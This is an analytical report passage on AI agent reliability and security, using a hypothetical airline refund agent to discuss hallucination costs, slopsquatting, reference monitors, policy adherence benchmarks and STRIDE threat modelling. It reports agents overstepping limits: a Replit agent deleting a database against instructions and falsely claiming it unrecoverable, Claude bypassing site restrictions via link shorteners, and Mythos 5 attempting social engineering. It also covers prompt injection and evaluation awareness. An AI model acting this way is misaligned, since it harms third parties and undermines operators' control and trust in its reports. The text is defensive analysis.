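Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score of 67 implies that it got about 12% wrong. Those wrong answers make up about 13% of the answers it gave and about 57% of the questions it didn't get right, so its error rate depends heavily on the denominator. The 13% is the relevant rate for somebody deciding whether to trust an answer to a similar question.

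The Gemini results show that a leading developer can train a model to decline when it doesn't know. But a low rate alone is weak evidence that a model is useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. The net score still rewards guesses that are more likely right than wrong, because its penalty of one point for a wrong answer corresponds to a threshold of 50% in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues. The refund agent would need a threshold of 99%.

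OpenAI's internal figures are much lower than the independent ones, but the two tests differ and outsiders can't tell how. Stanford researchers told Forlini (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026) that OpenAI gives barely any details of its test, not even the number of questions. Forlini also found that Astra's published rate fell from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and later returned to 4.2%. OpenAI attributed changes like this to noise of a few percentage points, which is large relative to a rate of 4%.

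None of these tests resembles the refund agent's job, which is to apply rules the airline has put in the prompt. The airline would have to measure how well the agent does this on its own refund claims.

### From a false statement to a loss

A false statement costs nothing by itself. Somebody has to believe it, or some program has to act on it, and nobody must catch the error in time. The expected loss per request is a product:

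> P(false statement) × P(it leads to action) × P(nobody catches it in time) × cost

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the airline's agent handles 50,000 requests a year and misstates a rule in 1% of them. If customers act on 40% of those statements, staff miss half of the resulting errors and each missed error costs $500, the airline loses $50,000 a year. Doubling the share of errors that staff catch would eliminate the loss, while halving the hallucination rate would reduce it to $25,000. In practice the steps are linked, because the most plausible false statements are the most likely to persuade customers and the hardest for staff to spot.

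The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes a real case much like the refund agent's. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but Air Canada's policy excluded claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied for the refund within a week. Months of correspondence followed, and Air Canada would not pay it.

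The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could therefore have caught the error, and that the airline wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the chatbot is "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

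Nobody established that the Air Canada case involved an AI hallucination, though people often cite it as an example of one. The tribunal noted that the airline gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A scripted chatbot with a mistake in its script could have produced the same reply, and the ruling would apply to it too.

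When an AI agent produces a false statement, a program may act on it before any customer or employee sees it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. By Lemkin's account on X, the agent deleted the app's live database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, then stated that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. Besides breaking his instruction, the agent had made a false claim that could have turned a temporary loss into a permanent one if Lemkin had believed it.

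Security teams use AI tools too, and Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, reports how often those tools mislead them. SANS, a company that trains security staff, received 536 responses from security and IT professionals whose organisations use AI or plan to. It asked how many times in the last 12 months an AI security tool had "provided guidance that led your team in the wrong direction". The answers were:

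| Times misled | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Never | 32% |
| 1–5 | 23% |
| 6–10 | 20% |
| 11–20 | 13% |
| More than 20 | 9% |
| Unknown | 3% |
| Doesn't use AI | 1% |

The four groups that were misled at least once add up to 65%, which SANS rounds to two-thirds.

The survey is good evidence that AI tools often waste security teams' time, but it doesn't give a hallucination rate. The question covers any wrong guidance, including ordinary false alarms, and leaves out how many times the tools were right and the consequences of the mistakes. Respondents also answered from memory, and Backslash, a security company, sponsored the survey.

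They have probably missed some errors as well. A team can identify a false alarm by investigating it, but has nothing to investigate when an AI tool overlooks an intruder. Only 25% of respondents said their organisations track the share of real threats that their AI catches, and 41% said they run the AI's analyses in parallel with traditional systems.

### Whether hallucination belongs in a threat model

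Hallucinations can be included in a threat model because an established definition of threat sources covers unintentional ones. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), known as SP 800-30, lists four types of threat source. Adversarial sources are people or groups who mean harm. Accidental sources are people who make mistakes in their everyday work. Structural sources are failures of equipment or software, and environmental sources include natural disasters and power cuts. An organisation that follows the guide already has to consider unintended losses, and a false promise harms a customer whether or not an attacker was involved.

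Hallucination doesn't fit neatly into any of these types. The accidental type covers human error, but a model can hallucinate without any employee making a mistake. The structural type is closer, but NIST uses it for software that fails through ageing, exhausted resources or conditions outside its expected range. A model can hallucinate while everything is working normally. An organisation could still list hallucination as a structural source, as long as it doesn't expect to find a repairable fault.

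The argument against including hallucination in a threat model is that random failures and attacks call for different reasoning. An engineer can measure how often a random failure happens, multiply that by the damage it does, and decide whether the result is acceptable. This doesn't work for an attack, because attackers look for the most damaging request instead of sending a random sample. Hernan and colleagues made this point about rare software flaws long before anyone used language models in operations.

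Suppose an improved refund agent wrongly pays out $500 on only one request in 10,000. Honest customers send 50,000 requests a year, so the airline expects to lose $2,500 a year, which it may well accept. The amount a fraudster could get depends on which requests fail. Failures might occur at random on any request, or customers might use 10,000 different wordings equally often, one of which always fails.

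| Who sends the requests | Failures strike at random | One wording always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customers, 50,000 requests | 5 failures expected, $2,500 | 5 failures expected, $2,500 |
| A fraudster who knows the agent's weakness, 100 requests | 1% chance of even one failure | 100 failures, $50,000 |

The average failure rate is the same in both columns, so they would be hard to tell apart by ordinary testing. A tester who tried 10,000 typical requests would have a 37% chance of seeing no failures in either case. Let f(x) be the chance that request x fails and P(x) the share of honest requests that are x. Testing on ordinary traffic estimates the average, Σ P(x)f(x), while the fraudster cares about the largest f(x).

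The fraudster still has to find the bad wording. Trying the 10,000 wordings one by one, they would need about 5,000 attempts on average to find it, and the airline might notice. But a fraudster with access to the same model could search privately, and anyone who found the wording could share it.

The law gives a company some protection when a customer deliberately provokes a false promise from its chatbot. Moffatt won partly because the tribunal found that they had reasonably relied on the chatbot, and such a customer couldn't honestly claim that. This protection doesn't help much if the agent has already sent the money.

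Hallucination therefore needs worst-case reasoning only if it is predictable enough for someone to exploit. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on software package names.

### Invented package names

Programmers usually rely on packages, which are ready-made pieces of software that they can install with one command from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. When a language model writes code that needs packages, it sometimes names ones that don't exist.

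Without an attacker, an invented package name is a nuisance, because the install command usually returns an error and the programmer looks for the right package. But almost anyone can register an unused name for free. In *slopsquatting*, an attacker asks models for code, collects the package names they invent and uploads malicious packages under those names. If a programmer later installs one at a model's suggestion, the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, estimates that collecting names on the scale of a large study would cost about $1,160.

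Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models name software packages that do not exist. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. In all, the models produced 205,474 different names of nonexistent packages.

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini), then checked the package names they produced against the live registries in November. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages did not exist when the models named them. The gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least for the one open model tested, but the lowest rate is no better than the lowest from 2024, which was 3.59%.

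That comparison may also overstate the older models' rates, because the 2024 figures may contain errors like those in the first versions of Churilov's study. Those versions checked names against an outdated list and counted some correct code as errors, and fixing these problems lowered every rate by about a fifth. Churilov also didn't test agents that can look up a package before naming it, or the strongest models available by the end of 2026.

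All five models invented the same 104 package names. These are under 5% of the 2,282 different invented names in the study, but they account for 42% of the times a model named a package that didn't exist. A typical name in this group came up about 26 times in 199,840 responses, or about once in 7,700. That rate is close to the refund agent's one in 10,000 and would look negligible in an ordinary test, but an attacker who registered the name could reach users of all five models.

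This attack differs from the refund fraud in that the attacker arranges for an existing failure to do harm, without choosing the programmer's request or making the model fail more often. Someone who analyzed only the accident would expect it to waste a few minutes and would miss the attack.

Expected loss still helps in deciding how urgent the problem is. Churilov found that in about six months somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%. One of those packages contained malware, another was an empty placeholder, and a third had no code. Churilov didn't inspect the other 22, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who wanted to keep the names from attackers. The registries also block some names. So attackers could easily exploit this weakness, but there is little evidence that many have.

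Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that period, with no detectable effect on how many were registered. However, the study was too small to detect a rise from 1% to anything less than about 10%. At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries removed.

Checking that a package exists before installing it offers no protection once an attacker has registered the invented name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of two small models that run on a programmer's own computer, found that half of the names the models invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality packages or lookalikes of real ones. Some of the study's 300 prompts were deliberate bait, so the share may differ in everyday use. Churilov's rates exclude such names because a name counted as invented only if no package had it at the time.

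A company can get firmer protection by letting its programmers and agents install only packages from an approved list. This control is deterministic, so it works however often the model invents names. The airline could similarly require its agent to cite a numbered rule for every refund and have the payment program confirm that the rule exists and is in force. That would stop payments under invented rule numbers, but not payments under a real rule that the agent has misread.

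## Whether an AI system follows its operator's rules

An airline's AI refund agent can cite a real rule, state it correctly and still approve a payment that the rule forbids. This is a failure of policy adherence, which is different from *staff compliance*, meaning whether employees follow their organisation's rules on using AI. A clerk who pastes a customer's medical records into a public chatbot may be breaking company rules, however well the chatbot behaves. When the airline's agent wrongly approves a late claim, no employee has broken a rule, so the airline has to restrict or redesign the agent rather than retrain or discipline staff.

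Hostile text in an email can make an agent break a rule, but agents also break rules when nobody is attacking them. Conventional systems handle both cases by enforcing rules outside the program that might break them.

### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them would write programs to take it over. James P. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed building such systems around a *reference monitor*. (This is not the Anderson who wrote the textbook chapters on security engineering.) A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

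- It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can change the monitor can switch it off.
- It must check every access. If designers let some programs skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works.

James Anderson used these requirements to explain why a commercial operating system of the time, GCOS III, was insecure. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended this restriction whenever the operating system did a job for the user. The operating system therefore had to count as part of the monitor, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

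The airline's payment program can meet the requirements for its $500 limit. The limit takes a few lines of code, and the airline can deny the agent permission to edit them. The program must also be the agent's only way to pay anyone. If the agent can issue travel vouchers through another tool that has no limit, the monitor no longer checks every payment.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider worked out the limits of this approach in 2000. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considers any mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a rule. Reference monitors, firewalls and most access controls work this way. They see only the steps so far, and can't tell what the program will do later or what it would have done with different input. Schneider proved that such a mechanism can enforce a rule only if the rule meets these conditions:

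1. Each run of the program either obeys or breaks the rule by itself, whatever happens in other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens afterwards can put it right.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules *safety properties*, meaning that some specified bad thing never happens. A monitor can enforce a safety property only if a computer can work out from the observed steps whether the next one breaks the rule, and the monitor can prevent that step. Basin et al. (2012) later refined the theory by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

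| Airline rule | Can a monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay no more than $500 without staff approval | Yes | The payment request contains the amount |
| Refund each booking only once | Yes | The monitor can keep a record of past refunds |
| Pay every valid claim eventually | No | However long a claim has waited, the airline might still pay it |
| Pay every valid claim within 14 days | No | The violation is plain on day 15, but a monitor can't stop the clock |
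| Let no reply depend on another customer's booking | Not exactly | The answer depends on what the agent would have written if that booking had been different |

"Do not mislead the customer" is even harder to monitor. An agent can mislead a customer by leaving something out, such as the deadline for a claim. But the agent may still mention the deadline while the conversation continues, so the monitor can't identify a point in the transcript where the agent broke the rule. The airline could tighten the rule to "send no misleading message", so that a later message couldn't undo a violation. But whether a message misleads depends partly on what the customer already believes, which the monitor can't observe. A second language model could estimate whether each reply misleads, but it could also be wrong.

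Schneider's theory does allow a monitor to enforce a stricter rule that implies the one the airline wants, though the stricter rule also blocks some harmless behaviour. For instance, the airline could let the agent send only a notice that staff will answer the claim, which would prevent it from misleading anyone about refunds but also from answering any questions. Monitors that can insert or hold back actions, as well as stop the program, can enforce somewhat more than safety properties, but they still need a test that a computer can carry out.

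### A rule written in a prompt

Suppose the airline removes the limit from the payment program and writes "never approve more than $500" in the agent's prompt. The model receives this instruction every time it runs, but nothing forces its output to comply. A customer can't delete the instruction, but other text in the prompt can outweigh it. How the instruction affects the model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, which nobody can analyse completely. The rule therefore meets none of the requirements for a reference monitor.

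As with backdoors and hallucinations, passing tests on typical claims doesn't show how the agent will handle unusual ones. James Anderson made the same complaint about the "tiger teams" that tried to break into military computers. When a team failed to get in, the system's security was still unknown.

A good benchmark score may not show that the agent used the written rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service agents in a simulated online shop and a simulated airline. Each agent gets a set of tools and a written policy. A language model plays the customer, and the score depends on whether the database ends up in the one correct state and the customer gets the information they need. The software enforces some of the rules itself, for example by returning an error if the agent tries to charge a card that isn't on the customer's profile. It leaves other rules to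 the agent, such as how many bags a passenger must pay for.

Yao and colleagues then deleted the policy from the prompt. In the shop, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. In the airline, where the rules are more arbitrary, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The older GPT-3.5 barely changed in the airline (10.8% to 9.6%), presumably because it had hardly used the policy. An agent can do well on rules that match common sense without relying on the written policy. The refund agent needs the written policy most for rules that go against common sense or sympathy, such as refusing a bereavement claim because the customer has already travelled.

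### Why adherence varies

An agent that usually follows a rule may break it when someone words a request differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents five rewordings of every task. Some models did noticeably worse on the rewordings, and the latest models had improved only modestly. Most models nevertheless coped well when the researchers made tools time out or return errors. An airline therefore can't assume that a rule it tested on "I'd like to cancel" also holds for "I can't make the trip any more".

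Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* (2026) warns that the vaguer the instructions, the more likely a model is to misinterpret them. For example, the rule "Refund customers in genuine hardship" leaves the model to decide what counts as genuine hardship, much as Megacorp's policy did not specify who needed to know.

Long conversations create a different problem because the policy becomes a small part of a prompt that also contains dozens of messages and tool results. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes forgot requests the customer had made at the start, or stopped after doing part of a job. For example, when a customer wanted the wrong address corrected on all their orders, the agent checked only one order. This evidence is indirect because the agent lost track of the customer's requests, not the operator's rules. Current models also handle long texts much better.

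An operator's instructions can also conflict. If the prompt tells the agent to be generous to bereaved customers and to demand a death certificate, the model has to choose which instruction to follow when a grieving customer has no certificate. It may choose differently for two customers in the same position. The airline can prevent much of this by stating which rule takes priority, but only for conflicts it has foreseen.

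Customers may also pressure an agent to break its operator's rules without lying or planting instructions. After a refusal, they may repeat the request, threaten a bad review or describe their debts. Developers train models to be helpful, and many tests measure helpfulness by whether the model completes the customer's request. In *FraudBench* (2026), by contrast, the caller tries to obtain something unsafe from a banking agent, which may have to refuse, refer the case to a person or keep a fraud check in place to pass the test.

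Random sampling, which developers control with a setting called temperature, adds further variation. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most likely next token. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero where they could and still found that outcomes varied between runs. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of their calculations, and on a busy server that order changes with the other requests being processed. A tiny difference can change which token the model chooses, and the rest of the answer depends on that token. Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, so some of the variation in those models may have come from random sampling.

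### Measuring adherence over repeated attempts

A single success rate hides this variation. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. Researchers estimate it by running each task n times, where n is at least k, and counting the successes, c:

> pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

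C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random from the n recorded runs all succeeded. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs, the estimate for k = 2 is C(9, 2)/C(10, 2) = 36/45, or 80%. For k = 8 it is 9/45, or 20%.

Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power would give 0.9⁸, or 43%. This method overestimates on average when n is small. The estimator is correct on average, though imprecise for any single task.

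If each attempt independently has probability p of following the rule, pass^k is pᵏ. An agent that follows a rule 95% of the time has a 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% chance of following it every time in eight attempts.

| Adherence per attempt | All of 8 attempts | All of 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 92% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 90% |

A customer who wants an improper refund needs the agent to break the rules only once. If the agent follows them 95% of the time, a customer who can try eight times has a 34% chance of getting the refund.

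These figures assume that attempts are independent and equally difficult, which isn't true of real claims. GPT-4o's average success rate in the shop was about 61%, which would give a pass^8 of about 2% under those assumptions (0.61⁸), but its measured pass^8 was just under 25% because it could do some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. With an average of 95%, pass^8 could be anywhere from 66%, if every claim carries the same risk, to 95%, if the agent always handles 95% of claims correctly and always gets the rest wrong. The agent that always fails on the same claims has the better score but is easier to exploit, like the agent with one wording that always fails.

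Attempts can also share a cause of failure. If the supplier updates the model on Monday, every claim on Tuesday goes through the changed model. A customer's second request in the same conversation isn't independent of the first either, because the earlier refusal is now in the prompt. That refusal may make a second one more likely, or the added pressure from the customer may make it less likely. To measure independent attempts, testers have to start a new conversation each time.

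τ-bench also measures success, which is not the same as adherence. An agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm has broken the policy, but the database ends up in the correct state and the run counts as a success. Conversely, when Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures in the shop, they attributed only about a quarter to misunderstanding the shop's rules or workings. More than half came from wrong details, such as choosing the wrong lamp or miscalculating a price.

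### Results from 2025 and 2026

The scores from 2024 are out of date, and some were too low. Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench contained errors such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous specifications. Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26, and all the models did markedly better on them.

They ran each task five times with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They also ran a general test of web research and file handling. To measure consistency they used a score that ignores whether the agent is any good:

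> consistency = the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

Here p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. Consistency was low for all the models. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can find more ways to attempt a task. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose a great deal, but overall reliability rose only slightly, mostly on the customer service tasks.

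The results are better for rule-breaking alone. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model read complete τ-bench transcripts and look for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and customers who persuaded the agent to bypass a policy. The most recent models broke these rules far less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation in every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount. This is a problem for a refund agent, but it is easy to fix because ordinary software can calculate the refund from the fare on record.

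This is the best recent evidence on policy adherence, but it covers only 26 tasks, and the language model that judged the transcripts makes mistakes. The study also left out deliberate attacks, and companies have since released stronger models. Agents have done worse on harder tests. *FraudBench* describes an earlier benchmark, τ-Knowledge, in which a banking agent has to find the relevant policy among roughly 700 documents before it acts, which is much harder than following a short policy in its prompt. Even strong reasoning models had low success rates there, although the callers' requests were legitimate.

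### Dividing the refund agent's rules

The airline can sort its rules by whether a program can check them. A program can check amounts, dates and past payments, but it can't decide whether a redundancy or a sick child counts as hardship. The airline has to leave that judgement to the model or to staff.

| Rule | Who applies it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pay no more than $500 without staff approval | Payment program | A customer splits a large claim into small ones, unless the program adds them up |
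| Refund each booking once, for no more than the fare | Payment program | The booking record is wrong |
| Pay no more than $1,500 a day in hardship refunds without staff approval | Payment program | Honest claims have to wait on a busy day |
| Refund only genuine hardship | Model | The model approves a bad claim or refuses a good one |
| Tell the customer the truth about their claim | Model | The model promises money that the payment program then blocks |

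Suppose the airline receives 1,000 hardship claims a year, averaging $300, and should refuse 200 of them. If the model wrongly approves 5% of those 200, the airline loses 10 × $300 = $3,000 a year. That is probably less than the cost of having staff read every claim.

If 100 people learn of a fraudulent story that always works and each claims $500 on the same afternoon, the per-claim limit allows all $50,000. The daily limit caps the loss at $1,500 a day, or $10,500 if the airline takes a week to notice. Valid claims come to about $660 on an average day, so the daily limit seldom blocks them. Both limits work however persuasive the story is, because the payment program does not read the story.

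These controls protect the airline's money better than they protect its customers. If the model wrongly refuses 5% of the 800 valid claims, 40 people a year lose money they are owed. The payment program can't detect these errors, because a refusal produces no payment request. Schneider's theory implies that a monitor able to stop improper payments still can't guarantee that proper ones are made. To catch wrongful refusals, the airline would have to send refusals to a person for review, or at least offer an appeal that the agent doesn't decide.

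The airline should also make the agent wait for the payment program's response before writing its reply. Otherwise the agent may tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the program has only sent the request to staff. Air Canada had to compensate Moffatt because of what its chatbot said about refunds, even though the chatbot had not made any payment.

### The comparison with human staff

Human clerks also apply rules inconsistently because they get tired, feel sorry for people or misremember the policy, but airlines still employ them. Microsoft recommends thinking of an AI system as "a very new, very junior person" who is clever, eager and sometimes extremely unintelligent. Before giving the system any consequential power, a manager should decide when it must stop and check, and what it must show so that somebody can tell whether it is on track.

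I think the objection is a persuasive argument against demanding perfection. Airlines limited clerks' spending and separated their duties long before anybody used language models, and the same measures suit an agent. The 5% error rate in the hardship example may be higher or lower than a clerk's. An airline could find out by giving clerks and the agent the same few hundred old claims, with some repeated in different words.

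An airline's 20 clerks have different weaknesses, so a story that fools one may not fool the next, and clerks talk to each other when the same story keeps turning up. An airline that uses one AI agent for every claim has a single set of weaknesses, and the agent may not remember earlier claims. A dishonest customer can also try the agent 50 times in one night without embarrassment.

The agent also has an advantage over a clerk because the airline can test it more thoroughly, running 10,000 test claims through it before it handles any money. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on how much it does alone. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful to a clerk who checks its work but unfit to issue refunds by itself.

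### Models that work around restrictions

The refund agent mostly errs by misjudging what a rule requires. Two reports from October 2026 describe a different kind of failure, in which a model worked around an obstacle or a task it could not complete.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping, for example by reaching data that a site had put behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026),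 the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

In some cases Claude used link-shortening services to get past limits in the tool that fetches web pages for it. These limits are a control outside the model, but they failed because the same page was available under an address the tool didn't restrict. Schneider anticipated this difficulty, noting that a monitor that forbids sending messages after reading a file works only if its designers have identified every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. Designers who move a rule out of the prompt therefore also have to find the other routes around it, and a capable model may find one they missed.

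The other report concerns a test of AI agents' hacking ability that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what the models could do. The developer Simon Willison quotes AISI's technical paper, which counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. Some of these actions targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get at its target through open-source software that other people maintain. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

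Part of the problem was that the testers hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people). Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. The institute had also misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, which pushed the agents towards more extreme methods. The agents' behaviour was a failure of judgement more than of policy adherence, because the operator had set no rule against social engineering.

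However, a clearer instruction might not have been enough. In October, AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. Asking an agent to explain a rule is therefore a poor test of whether it will follow the rule during a task.

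Neither report gives a failure rate that an airline could apply to its refund agent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* cautions that tests of hacking ability are unusually likely to produce such behaviour. When Anthropic replicated some earlier security incidents, its newer models took harmful actions less often, though still at rates it found concerning.

### Treating the model as an insider

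In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed that companies treat advanced models as insider risks, like powerful employees who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports seven rules, including an emergency brake, and the phrase "Trust the model the least". Free Press Journal's *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'* reports that he also wants tamper-proof logs, independent audits and disclosure of security failures. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) summarises his argument that companies deploying advanced AI should not simply rely on the model makers' assurances.

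The October reports mostly support this. The models already had access to the internet and to tools, and used that access in ways their operators did not intend. Insider controls suit this situation because they work even when nobody knows why an agent misbehaved. A spending limit stops the same payment whether the agent misread a rule, followed a planted instruction or contains a backdoor. That matters when investigators can't settle what happened. AISI, for example, remained uncertain how far Mythos 5 had recognised that it was dealing with real people.

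The emergency brake is easy to overrate because somebody has to notice the problem before using it. The activity in AISI's test began on 25 July, and the institute's security team detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. A refund agent can pay a hundred fraudulent claims in far less than three days. A daily limit stops the payments even if nobody is watching, and the brake can then prevent another loss the next day. After the earlier incidents, Anthropic built an automatic version of the brake for its own tests. A classifier checks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is faster than waiting for a person to notice, but a classifier can miss things that a fixed limit would catch.

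Some of the usual protections against insiders have no obvious equivalent for a model. Employees can lose their salaries, reputations and sometimes their liberty, and companies rely on this at least as much as on technical controls. Nobody has shown that warning a model of consequences has a similar effect. Employers can also use references and a clean record to help predict how a person will behave next year, but a model's record is less useful for this because the supplier can replace the model overnight. The independent audits that Nadella recommends may also make a model look better than it is. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs more often described the situation as a test, so an auditor can't be sure how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

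## Whether existing threat models can cover AI systems

A spending limit stops an improper refund whatever caused it, but the airline will set the limit only if somebody thought of the failure beforehand. Threat models are meant to help people find such failures in advance. STRIDE, Kohnfelder and Garg's list of six threats to conventional software, covers many of the refund agent's weaknesses, but none of the six naturally includes the agent inventing a rule or breaking one without prompting.

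### The refund agent under STRIDE

An analyst who follows Hernan and colleagues would start with a diagram. In it, the customer, the airline's staff and the model's supplier are interactors. The model and the payment program are processes, and the rules store and the file of weights are data stores. Emails and payment requests are data flows.

Working through these elements produces useful findings even without considering what is special about AI. A thief could log in as a customer (spoofing). A customer could deny having submitted a claim (repudiation). The agent could show one customer another's booking (information disclosure), and somebody could delay honest claims by sending thousands of very long attachments (denial of service). STRIDE's usual remedies apply to all four threats.

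The agent's four characteristic failures are harder to place, partly because most of them come in several versions.

| Failure | Version | Best category | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned source | An intruder edits the rules store | Tampering | Easy |
| Poisoned source | An email contains a hidden instruction to pay | Elevation of privilege | Easy: the customer directs a payment that only the airline may authorise |
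| Poisoned source | False forum posts enter the training data | Tampering | Stretched: nobody altered the data after collection |
| Poisoned source | A customer attaches a forged doctor's note | Spoofing | Stretched: the customer is genuine and the clinic isn't part of the system |
| Corrupted model | A thief replaces the weights | Tampering | Easy |
| Corrupted model | The supplier's own training left a backdoor | Tampering | Stretched: the file is the one the supplier released |
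| Invented rule | The agent promises a refund under a rule that never existed | None | – |
| Known rule not followed | A customer talks the agent into paying | Elevation of privilege | Stretched: customers are allowed to ask for refunds |
| Known rule not followed | The agent pays an invalid claim unprompted | None | – |

Stretching a category can cause trouble because each category suggests a type of control. Tampering suggests hashes and signatures, which would detect the thief's file but accept every forum post. An analyst who classifies the hidden instruction as tampering might protect the email in transit, which doesn't help when the attacker wrote the email. If the analyst classified it as elevation of privilege instead, they would ask what the agent can do after reading the email. The analyst could report that STRIDE covered prompt injection in either case, but only the second classification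 would have made the airline safer.

An analyst could miss the failures that have no category, such as a rule the agent invents, because the six categories mostly describe things that people do to a system. Asking who could tamper with the rules store won't reveal a rule that was never in it. Kohnfelder and Garg counted accidents as threats, so their definition doesn't exclude an invented rule. Schneider's broad sense of integrity includes producing the right output, so an analyst could count the invented rule as tampering. But tampering would then cover every mistake the agent can make, which is too broad to help an analyst find specific threats.

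One could fairly defend STRIDE as a security checklist that leaves ordinary mistakes for testers to find. This division works if the testers know they are responsible for finding those mistakes and can say how often the agent is allowed to be wrong.

### What the extensions add

Two recent proposals modify STRIDE. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) keeps the six categories but redefines each one for AI. (Mauri and Damiani used the same name in 2021 for a different method.) *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original meanings and adds a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents.

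Other organisations publish catalogues of attacks. NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy, AI 100-2, defines the main types of attack on models. MITRE's ATLAS lists attackers' tactics and techniques in the style of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for conventional systems. OWASP has one top-ten list for language-model applications and another for agents. Cisco's framework, by Chang and colleagues, combines security with content safety, the prevention of harmful output. It lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques.

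| Framework | What it adds | What it leaves out | Failures without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE-AI | AI versions of all six threats, such as poisoning for tampering and bypassing safety training for elevation of privilege | Attacks through images or sound; models trained by trial and error | No category |
| ASTRIDE | A category for prompt injection, poisoned memory and unsafe tool use; software that reads system diagrams | A security property for the new category to protect | No category, since the new one covers attacks |
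| NIST AI 100-2 | Definitions and mitigations for evasion (inputs altered to fool a model), poisoning, privacy attacks and model theft | Day-to-day guidance for security teams | Outside its subject |
| MITRE ATLAS | A detailed matrix of documented attacks | Attacks that nobody has documented; harmful content | Outside its subject |
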